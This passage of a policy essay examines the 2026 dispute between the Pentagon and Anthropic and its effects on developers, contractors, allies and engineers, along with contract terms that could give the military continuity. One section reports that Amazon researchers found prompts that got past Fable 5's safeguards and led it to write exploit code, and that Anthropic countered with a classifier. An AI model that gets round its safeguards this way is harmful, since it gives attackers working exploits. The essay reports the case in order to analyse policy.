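Hold-up is also less of a problem when the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other. The Pentagon wants a new model several times a year, so it has a reason not to mistreat a developer whose next model it will need.

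The contract gives the Pentagon little leverage over a company of Anthropic's size. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. The contract's ceiling was $200 million over two years, slightly more than one day's revenue at that rate. Anthropic was smaller when the dispute began, but even then it feared losing other sales far more than losing the agreement. The government's leverage comes from its power over those sales, because it can scare off defence contractors or restrict whom the company may serve. It can also offer something worth more than the contract, the status of a trusted partner, which RUSI noted may be a commercial advantage in itself.

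### Which developers signed

Anthropic's main rivals all reached agreements for classified work within about two months of Hegseth's ultimatum.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | xAI, now part of SpaceX | All lawful uses |
| 27–28 February | OpenAI | Lawful uses, but OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms |
| 27 April | Google | "Any lawful government purpose"; Google will adjust its safety settings at the government's request |
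| 1 May (joint announcement) | SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle | "Lawful operational use" |

The designation cannot explain xAI's decision. Before the ultimatum, the company had told the Pentagon it would accept "all lawful use" at any level of classification, and it signed the day before Hegseth met Amodei. OpenAI and Google were already negotiating by then. A senior official was confident both would accept the same terms, but people familiar with the talks told Axios this was far from certain.

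Google is the most useful case because it had two months to watch what happened to Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), Google amended an existing contract while its researchers were protesting. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described the deal as more permissive than OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) observed in May that Google could defend it by arguing that refusing the language carried "significant legal and business risks". Those risks are the penalty term in the hold-up calculation, and they apparently pushed Google towards signing.

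But competition could have produced the same result. By late April the Pentagon already had agreements with two of Google's rivals, so it needed Google less and could hold out for better terms. Google could also tell its critics that other companies had agreed.

The Pentagon's supply of frontier AI was narrower than the list of eight companies named on 1 May suggests. Emil Michael described two of them, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as infrastructure companies. Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA, had not publicly released a model by July, when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the agreements. A Pentagon spokesperson said that some of the companies were still finalising the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and the Pentagon did not say when their models would be available or what it was paying.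 The War Department's official announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, presented the deals as a way to avoid depending on a single vendor.

Officials also hoped that the new deals would push Anthropic to give up its reservations, according to a New York Times report that Warren cited. But Anthropic was still fighting its exclusion in court in October, so the pressure had not persuaded it by then, whatever its effect on other companies.

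### Which developers held back

The clearest case of a developer holding back came before the designation. In early 2026 the Pentagon ran a $100 million contest for technology to control drone swarms by voice. Google submitted one of the successful proposals but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). OpenAI took part only to turn voice commands into digital instructions and stayed out of drone control and target selection.

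Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic entered the same contest while it was arguing with the Pentagon over its limits. Anthropic thus offered to do specialised military work during an open dispute, while another developer pulled out of such work without being in one. A company's own ethics and commercial plans can evidently matter more than how the government has treated it.

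Google set another limit when it signed in April. A spokesperson said that giving the Pentagon access to its models "stops short" of developing bespoke ones, UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* reported. A bespoke military model is the kind of investment that hold-up should discourage, since Google could sell it to almost nobody else. However, Google had been wary of such work since it left Project Maven in 2018, and its spokesperson did not mention Anthropic. The hold-up explanation will look stronger if, in a few years, Google builds bespoke models for banks or hospitals but still refuses to build them for the Pentagon.

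### Contractors left, but agencies kept asking

Defence contractors complied fastest. On 25 February the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how far they relied on Claude, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 3 March, two days before the Pentagon made the designation public, Lockheed promised to "follow the president's and the Department of Defense's direction". Haider (2026) reported in *Lockheed Pledges To Ax Anthropic's Claude AI After Trump Ban* that the company expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single AI vendor.

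Lawyers told Reuters that contractors would probably comply even though the ban might fail in court (Reuters' *Defense contractors, like Lockheed, seen removing Anthropic's AI after Trump ban* (2026)). Smaller firms did comply. Capital Brief quoted Alexander Harstrick of J2 Ventures, an investor in defence start-ups, as saying that ten of its companies had stopped relying on Claude for defence work and were replacing it, and that they were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements". The designation covers only defence work, but after the appeals court upheld it in September, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

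This caution is sensible for a contractor. Lockheed depends heavily on the Pentagon and can replace Claude with another model, so it would have lost far more than it could gain by quarrelling on Anthropic's behalf. This is good evidence that the government can control companies that depend on its orders. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers, which have other customers. Removing a program also takes much less goodwill than helping the military understand one.

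Government agencies kept using Anthropic's models and asking for new ones. The military's Central Command reportedly used Claude in air strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's order. In April, civilian agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could have Mythos, and the office said it was looking into it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House and the company were discussing terms.

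Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 19 April, cited two sources who said the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was already using Mythos Preview. One of them said its use was spreading within the Pentagon. Anthropic had restricted access to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a wider release. Two days before the report, Amodei had met the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary to discuss how the government might use Mythos, and both sides called the meeting productive.

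Anthropic was therefore supplying its best model to part of the department it was suing. This is strong evidence against the simple claim that a punished company stops cooperating. Britain's counterparts to the NSA also had access, through the AI Security Institute, although the British government had threatened nobody. But Anthropic had chosen the recipients of Mythos, and most of them used it to find weaknesses in their own systems, which was far from anything Anthropic's two limits ruled out. The episode shows that a punished company will still do work it approves of, whereas Hegseth wanted help with work Anthropic did not approve of.

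### The export control directive of June 2026

Lutnick's June order to cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models was a different kind of force because it restricted the company's sales. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence.

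The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals abroad and those in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

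The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic complied, but argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

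The concern turned out to come from Amazon, whose researchers had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker ones, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, cutting off Fable 5 protected very little. This is Anthropic's own account, though the company said that government testers at CAISI had examined its safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

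Over the next two weeks Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the report together. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests, and said it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

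The government got commitments in return. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarised a letter in which Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. He kept the power to reimpose the controls if the company fell short. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Lutnick had said publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic also promised earlier access for government testers, staff to work beside them, and a share of its computing power for government research.

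Within 18 days, Anthropic had promised more help than before to a government it was suing, but force may not have been the reason. Anthropic had been working with the government on testing before release for nearly two years. It had also spent the ten weeks to the end of June helping officials with an executive order on voluntary testing, which Trump signed on 2 June. Some of the promises continued that work, and Anthropic might have made the rest without being forced. The dispute was also easier to settle than the one with Hegseth, because both sides wanted to stop hackers from misusing the model and Anthropic could fix a classifier without giving up a principle.

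The directive had nothing to do with how the military uses a model, so other developers learned that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not protect them from a similar order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls on their users' nationality. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," Sam Altman wrote. RUSI had warned that a government can compel what companies now offer voluntarily. The request to OpenAI came two weeks after the directive, so it was hard to treat as optional.

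The directive also gave companies a new reason to be careful about disclosing faults. The directive began with a finding by researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud service. Every customer then lost access to the model over a fault that Anthropic considered minor. A company that finds a borderline fault in a partner's model may well now tell the partner before the government, or ask its lawyers before telling either.

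### Allies' doubts about American models

Citizens of allied countries lost access under the order, though their governments had done nothing to provoke it. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release, yet Lutnick's terms made no exception for British officials. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off the models a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France that month, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive.

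An ally that depends on an American model also has a hold-up problem. Its defence ministry can pay to build Claude into its systems, train staff and rewrite procedures, then lose access to the model because of a dispute in Washington. The ministry can't protect itself by bargaining with Anthropic, because Anthropic doesn't control that risk. It may therefore invest less in American models, even if it fully trusts the company.

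There were signs of this in June. A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans to design what they called Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission announced a package on technological sovereignty, with measures to support open-source AI and build up European computing capacity. RUSI thought the directive and the executive order would encourage such efforts. It also expected some countries to turn to models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from China's Alibaba.

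The directive probably did not prompt the British or European plans, since projects of that size take months to prepare, but it gave their supporters a recent example to cite. Announcing a sovereign model is much cheaper than training one that can compete with Claude, so the announcements matter less than whether these governments are still funding their models in a few years. If they are, the United States will have lost some influence over its allies' military AI, and the allies will have spent a great deal to copy something they could have bought.

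### A request about cryptography

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. Only a small team coordinating with the agency would continue the work. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. As recently as July, Anthropic had published such results openly in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened systems in use.

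The two companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described the government's efforts as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". The NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), so exactly what it wanted remains unclear.

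If the newspaper was right, the request appeared to achieve less than the June order because research continued. But the companies took measures aimed at the actual danger, and no customer lost access to a product. In June the government had forced a complete shutdown and then spent two weeks working out with Anthropic what the problem was. The two cases are not entirely comparable, because the dangers were different and the NSA did not need an immediate halt if, as the companies said, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies also knew that ignoring a request could lead to an order.

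Anthropic and OpenAI behaved alike in December, although the government had penalised only Anthropic. Both had shared their findings, and both signed the same statement. If the events of the spring had made Anthropic secretive, it would probably have shown here. But the weaknesses were in other people's mathematics, and reporting them made the companies look capable and responsible. This doesn't show that either company would be as willing to tell the Pentagon about its own model's mistakes.

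### Signing and candour

None of these cases has a proper comparison group. Measuring the designation's effect would require knowing how OpenAI and Google would have acted if Hegseth had simply cancelled Anthropic's contract. They might well have signed anyway, since Anthropic's departure would have left the same gap on the classified networks for its rivals to fill. The signatures are evidence against the prediction that developers would leave defence work at once, but we can't tell from them whether the penalty made the others more willing or less.

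Answers to the questions in Warren's letter could narrow this down. She asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies terms that it had not offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed between 28 February and 1 May. If OpenAI's protections had shrunk over those two months, that would suggest the penalty had strengthened the Pentagon's bargaining position. She also asked which companies had negotiated and failed to agree, though the answer would not include any developer that quietly decided not to bid.

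Ten months is also too short to see much of any effect on cooperation. A company can sign an agreement in a week, but it decides over years how many engineers to assign to military work and whether to build models for it.

Signing is also weak evidence of candour. The June commitments require Anthropic to report certain events, such as malicious use of its models, but not an engineer's private doubts about a model, so a frightened company can meet every formal duty without volunteering anything more.

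The Pentagon is well placed to find out whether suppliers are becoming less open about their models' faults. It tests every new model before operational use, so it could record whether the supplier had already disclosed each fault its testers find. With several suppliers on its networks, it could compare them with one another and over time. If the share of undisclosed faults rose across the industry after the government punished one developer, that would be evidence that the others had become less candid.

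## Can the military get good AI without willing engineers?

When the Pentagon's testers find a fault in a new model, someone has to work out the cause and fix it. The testers can see what the model does but not how its developer made it. If the developer keeps the model's inner workings private, as Claude's does, much of the repair falls to a fairly small number of engineers, who can quit whatever contract their employer has signed.

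### What the developer's staff do

Suppose a model that summarises intercepted messages starts reporting planned meetings as if they had already happened. An analyst who checks the originals will notice. The integrator can check the instructions it wrote for the model and the software that fetches the messages. If neither is at fault, the developer has to investigate, because only it has the training data, the earlier versions of the model and the people who remember what they changed. Its engineers might find that a late round of training, meant to make answers shorter, had taught the model to drop words such as "may".

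Users can adapt a model considerably by writing better instructions, but changing what it refuses usually takes further training or a change to its safeguards. Those safeguards need constant upkeep because people keep finding ways around them. In June, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique Amazon had found. The classifier also blocked more coding requests that were harmless, so someone had to judge how many of these wrongly blocked requests were tolerable.

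Deciding whether an update is safe is probably the hardest of these jobs. A new version can be better on average but worse at one important task, and the military's tests will catch this only if they include that task. The developer's staff know what changed, so they know where to look. A source close to the Pentagon's talks with the companies asked Axios whether a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour would be too dangerous to accept. If that were the chance per prompt, and each of the Pentagon's three million staff sent one prompt a day, the model would behave unpredictably about three times a day.

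### Why an order may not get the work done

Much of these engineers' skill is tacit knowledge, which they have never written down and often could not. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab to argue that this makes force self-defeating. Labs have no reliable method for building a leading model. Finding out why a training run succeeded or disappointed takes intricate work, and a handful of specialists can determine whether a lab is at the frontier or average.

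In the essay's invented scenario, the government makes a lab retrain its model to remove refusals. The lab delivers, but takes twice as long as usual. People stop working late, write more formally and document their decisions to protect themselves. Three or four important people then leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, and their replacements have to learn fragile systems that nobody fully described. The delay spreads to work unrelated to the government.

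Officials have few legal means of securing engineers' willing work. An order under the Defense Production Act binds the company, but its engineers can resign, and California does not enforce agreements that would stop them joining a competitor. Those who stay can do only what they are told. A manager can check whether they delivered a retrained model on time, but can't easily check whether they looked hard for failures nobody had asked about.

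The American nuclear weapons programme shows how much knowledge an owner can lose when skilled staff leave. In the 2000s it needed to make more of a classified material, codenamed Fogbank, for ageing warheads. The government owned the designs and had made the material itself in the 1980s. But it had kept few records of the process and almost all the experts had left, so relearning it delayed the work by a year and cost $69 million, the Government Accountability Office found in 2009. Engineers at Los Alamos later discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance the first makers had not known.

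But those experts had retired, and nobody had forced them to do anything. jhallard's account of how coercion affects effort is a thought experiment that assumes staff object to the order. At a lab where most engineers thought the government was right, an order might barely slow the work.

### Who else could do the work

The military can avoid dealing with the developer by using open-weight models, which it can run and retrain on its own machines. It still needs capable engineers but can hire them from anywhere. The main drawbacks are that these models are older and that most of their developers do not publish all the training data. jhallard estimated that American labs led Chinese ones by about seven months in early 2026, and thought such a lag mattered little for some military work but a lot for cyber operations. An older model is probably good enough to summarise reports, for example.

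Integrators are another substitute. Palantir's engineers chose a company known for defence work, and they can handle most of the adaptation done outside the model. The government can also hire its own people, although ordinary federal salaries are capped below $200,000 and the leading labs pay their best researchers many times that. Government engineers can be unwilling too. The Defense Digital Service brought technologists into the Pentagon for fixed tours from 2015, but in April 2025 Politico reported that nearly all its remaining staff were resigning under pressure from the administration's cost-cutting team.

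The automation of AI research may weaken the argument more than any of these. jhallard concedes that a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers falls apart under government pressure, while one with 15 executives and largely automated research would look more like an ordinary defence contractor. Labs have automated more of their research since the essay appeared, so the engineers' bargaining power is probably shrinking, though the military will still need someone who understands a model well enough to say when not to use it.

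All of this matters less if plenty of engineers at frontier labs are happy to do defence work. The best-known evidence that they aren't comes from Google.

### Project Maven and what Google did next

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to develop software to detect and classify objects in drone footage, and gave Google an 18-month contract. Google described its part as non-offensive. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms.

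The protest changed Google's policy for several years but did not stop Project Maven. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. Maven grew into a system that supports targeting, and by 2026 it was running on Claude. So the Pentagon replaced Google's engineers with other suppliers', although the public record doesn't show how much time or quality it lost by switching.

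Google also made a second protest harder. A former employee who resigned over Maven said the company later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). In February 2025 Google removed the explicit pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

### The letters and resignations of 2026

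On the day of Hegseth's deadline, two coalitions that included staff of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI asked their companies to refuse unrestricted military use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for Anthropic's two limits to apply to Gemini, Google's model. Dean, acting in a personal capacity, soon signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

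The largest letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to hold to the same limits together. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* gave an early count of 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly a thousand.

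Google still signed its classified agreement in April. Nearly 600 employees had opposed the deal in another letter when news of it leaked, and a researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, said in May that the number had reached about a thousand. That is well under 1% of the more than 180,000 people Google's parent company employs. But the researcher also told Nolan that many staff did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it. OpenAI's staff and customers had more effect. After they protested, Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and renegotiated part of it.

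A few people left. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March, objecting that the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kanchwala (2026) reported in July, in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spent months pressing for stronger restrictions before he quit. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes having lunch with Dean, sending the chief executive a direct message, and proposing a framework that nobody at Google evaluated.

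Two more DeepMind staff resigned in October. One was Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who thought Google's oversight was too weak for classified military work and said the company seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC interviews. The other was Sofia Liguori, an engineer in London who had joined to work on electrical grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the agreement.

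Liguori's case is the clearest published example of the withdrawn effort that jhallard describes. For a time, Google employed her but got no work from her. The military may have lost nothing, since her field was civilian. The four named departures are also too few to call an exodus, even if others left quietly.

All four worked for companies that had accepted the Pentagon's terms. They objected to what the military might do with the models, and the government had not punished either employer or ordered it to do anything. A government that stopped compelling companies would still have to persuade people like them.

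DeepMind's British staff have since tried to turn their objections into a contractual right. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles such disputes in the UK, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The application covered about 1,000 people in product-focused roles, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), which put the number of staff at 1,200, reported in December that organisers want staff to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including technology that automates killing. If staff won that right, Google could still do military work, but it would have to find out which of its engineers were willing.

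### What surveys of engineers found

People who sign letters are not a random sample. Two surveys, by Georgetown University's CSET and the research organisation RAND, tried to reach a broader group. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reported CSET's results, and CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* later compared them with RAND's.

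| | CSET | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March to May 2020 | December 2020 to April 2021 |
| Respondents | 160 people with AI skills at US AI companies | 1,178 software engineers from large technology companies, defence contractors and leading computer science courses |
| Response rate | 4% | 1.1% |
| Subject of the main question | Feelings about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding | Comfort with particular military uses of AI |
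| Main result | 38% positive, nearly 40% neutral, under a quarter negative | Most comfortable with many uses, 71% uncomfortable with lethal force that nobody supervises |

When CSET asked people how they felt in general about joining a Pentagon-funded AI project, only 7% felt extremely negative. Those who were reluctant most often worried about causing harm or were uncomfortable with how the Pentagon would use the technology. The strongest attractions were interesting research and the chance to do good. When CSET varied the purpose of a hypothetical project, people were more willing to work on humanitarian relief than on battlefield or back-office tasks.

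RAND's respondents were also "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective and non-battlefield uses, such as help after natural disasters. But at three large technology companies, at least a third of the engineers were uncomfortable with lethal uses, according to Executive Gov (2022).

Both surveys have serious weaknesses. Only 140 people answered CSET's question, so the 38% could easily be off by eight points in either direction even if the sample were perfectly random. Nearly everyone CSET invited ignored the invitation. Removing the references to national defence from the invitation made no clear difference to the response rate, which suggests that people were not avoiding the subject, but CSET could not rule out that those who replied held unusual views. (Its later comparison gives slightly different figures for the same survey, 164 responses and a rate of 1.4%.) Both surveys also predate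 ChatGPT and the events of 2026, and neither singled out the people who train frontier models.

They are still good evidence against the idea that engineers as a group reject military work. Engineers object mostly to lethal force without supervision, which is close to one of the two limits Anthropic tried to keep. The Pentagon could probably staff intelligence analysis, logistics and cyber defence with volunteers. It would have more trouble finding them for autonomous weapons, where a failure that the developer's staff missed could be fatal.

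People who had worked on Pentagon projects were more positive than those who had not. Working with the Pentagon may have changed their minds, or people who already liked it may have been more likely to take the jobs. If contact does improve opinions, that is a reason to have engineers and military users meet in person.

### Cleared engineers beside the users

Companies seem to want this kind of contact. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They preferred developing a product with the buyer in stages over building one to fixed requirements.

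OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), for example, promises "forward-deployed" engineers, who have security clearances and are placed with the customer, and cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". An engineer working beside the analysts in the earlier example might hear about the imaginary meetings within days. Anthropic, which cannot read the military's prompts, would have to wait for someone to report them.

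The promise that OpenAI's researchers will be "in the loop" is vague. In discussions of weapons, the phrase often means that a person must approve each action. OpenAI published contract wording on permitted uses but only a one-sentence summary of the staffing terms, and the summary includes neither a number of staff nor any power to halt a use. Michael had just fought Anthropic over what he took to be an approval role, so he is unlikely to have granted one to OpenAI's researchers. They can probably advise, investigate and improve the safeguards.

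The arrangement takes up scarce staff and a lot of time. US security clearances normally require citizenship, and the labs employ many foreigners, so a company may have to send a cleared engineer even when an uncleared colleague understands the fault better. The cleared engineer may also be unable to describe the fault to that colleague.

The larger risk is dependence on the supplier. Ma reported that Michael told a podcast Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the Pentagon and that its rivals had been less active in providing such engineers. The close support that made Claude useful thus also helped make the Pentagon reliant on it, which alarmed him. Because embedded engineers work for the seller, they may also recommend another purchase when a simpler tool would do, or play down a fault just before a renewal. The military can limit these risks by having its own testers approve each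 new version and its own staff learn to make repairs alongside the company's engineers.

OpenAI also said that the Pentagon would convene a working group of leaders from AI labs, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. The group could settle questions that affect every supplier, but it will hear about a problem such as a misread radar image only if the engineers who noticed it tell its members.

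### Secondments, fixed tours and reservists

Engineers can also work for the armed forces temporarily. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the American think tank CSIS, recommends several ways to arrange this in Britain as a stopgap while the Ministry of Defence trains its own buyers. The brief does so because a 2025 parliamentary inquiry found that AI expertise had limited influence on decisions about what to buy. JSP 936, the ministry's directive on dependable AI, already requires outside support where its own staff lack the competence.

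The proposed secondments would place experts from companies and universities in the ministry's procurement teams for a limited time. CSIS models them on the Zig-Zag scheme that the ministry announced for its finance staff in April 2026. A related "tour of duty" would let specialists serve a fixed term while keeping their ties to industry. The National Armaments Director's group, which oversees procurement, would run both schemes with the ministry's commercial staff. An existing advisory group of AI experts would help find candidates.

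An engineer seconded from an AI company who has trained models can tell a buyer which of a supplier's claims to doubt. The company loses a good engineer for months, and somebody has to make up the difference between industry and civil service pay. If the company pays, the secondee has a reason to favour it. Even if someone else pays, a secondee who expects to return to the company may hesitate to reject its bid, and may learn its rivals' prices and weaknesses.

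Britain's new fast lane for software and AI aims to award contracts within three months, so a secondee on a one-year tour could see several competitions involving a former or future employer. The ministry would have to keep that person out of those decisions and restrict what they could work on after returning. These limits would make the secondee less useful, especially in a field with only a few leading companies. Academics would have fewer conflicts of interest, but often less recent experience building frontier models.

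Reservists keep their civilian jobs and serve part-time. CSIS suggests extending an AI reservist route to procurement specialists, as Britain's Joint Cyber Reserve Force does for civilians with computer security skills. The military gets up-to-date knowledge fairly cheaply and can call on people it has already cleared. However, in a crisis a reservist's employer may need them at the same time as the military does, and a few weeks a year is too little to diagnose a difficult fault.

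An American scheme shows how serious the conflicts of interest can be. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They came from Palantir, OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab, and the first two companies were selling to the Pentagon. Senior executives can make useful introductions, but they also have the most to gain from a sale and usually know less about a model's failures than the people who trained it. A scheme for working engineers would give the army more of the knowledge it lacks.

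### A route for technical doubts

Engineers who stay at their companies need a safe way to report what worries them. Google says it has dedicated channels for this and strict rules against retaliation. According to 王, Liguori told the BBC that staff feared for their careers and felt watched. Both could be true, since a channel doesn't help much if people are afraid to use it. The channel also takes their concerns to managers who have a contract to protect.

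Aviation has a better model. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers about mistakes and near misses. It removes their names before sharing the lessons, and the regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish them. People report because NASA, unlike the regulator, cannot take away their licences.

A military version could let a developer's engineer report a suspected fault to a cleared office separate from both the company and the Pentagon's contract negotiators. The office would need secure systems for classified details and staff who could tell serious warnings from trivial ones. Some reports would be objections to policy presented as technical faults. Staff could pass these to the officials responsible for policy and still investigate any real fault. The worst outcome would be if the Pentagon penalised a supplier because of a report,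 since engineers elsewhere would then stop sending them.

### Telling engineers what the work is for

Engineers can imagine the worst about a project when it is kept secret. CSET researchers have urged the Pentagon to explain how it intends to use what engineers build, and RAND recommended discussing some of the details with software engineers.

Microsoft tried a version of this in 2018, when it announced that it would bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract. Its president, Brad Smith, explained publicly why the company wanted to work with the military and said it would support employees who preferred to move to other projects. Some staff still called on Microsoft to withdraw, but it kept its bid and won the contract in October 2019. The Pentagon later cancelled the project for other reasons.

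If engineers are told how the military will use their work, some will decline, and an enemy may learn something from the description. The description can also become false. Google said its work on Maven was non-offensive, which would not describe what Maven became well. An any-lawful-use clause makes honest notice harder, because the officials who sign it do not know every use they will want. They could describe the broad kinds of work they plan, such as logistics or target selection, and tell the developer's staff when they add another.

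Moving to other work is also harder at a frontier lab than it was at Microsoft. Google does not build custom models for the Pentagon, so an engineer who improves Gemini's ability to read images improves it for both hospitals and the military, and has no separate military project to decline.

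## Can a contract give the military certainty without force?

Engineers at a frontier lab who cannot decline military work have to rely on the limits their employer wrote into its contracts. Commanders rely on the same contracts to keep a model running until an operation ends. Careful drafting can give both groups much of what they want, provided the lab and the military negotiate before the military depends on the model.

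The Pentagon's experience with aircraft shows why it helps to negotiate contract terms early. The Air Force wanted to maintain its C-17 transport planes at its own depots, but it had not secured the rights to the technical data it needed, and some suppliers declined to hand the data over. Business Law Today recounts that the Government Accountability Office found similar problems with the F-22 and the C-130J in 2006. The Department of Defense's *DoD IP Guidebook* (2025) now advises officials to negotiate such rights before they award a contract, when the government has more leverage. The Pentagon tried to change the terms of use with Anthropic when Claude was already in service.

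### Keeping the service running

CSIS recommends that the UK Ministry of Defence write a standard set of continuity clauses into its larger AI contracts. The ministry's AI directive already calls for access to data and models, but this is little help if the supplier goes bankrupt, leaves the market or refuses to cooperate.

The simplest of these clauses sets a minimum notice period before a supplier withdraws its model or materially changes it. Frontier developers would probably accept this. Amodei had already offered to help with a handover, and an Anthropic executive told a court that the company could update Claude only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). A developer might want an exception for dangerous faults, but the contract could instead require it to warn the military at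 once and let the military decide whether to switch the model off. Anthropic can't promise British buyers six months' notice, however, if the US government orders it to cut off foreigners the same evening, as Lutnick did in June.

Under an escrow clause, the developer deposits a copy of the model's weights with a neutral company, which releases it to the military only in agreed circumstances. Businesses have long used escrow to protect themselves in case a software supplier fails. CSIS proposes adding the training data and configuration files to the deposit, and letting the ministry recover the deposit if the supplier fails or refuses access.

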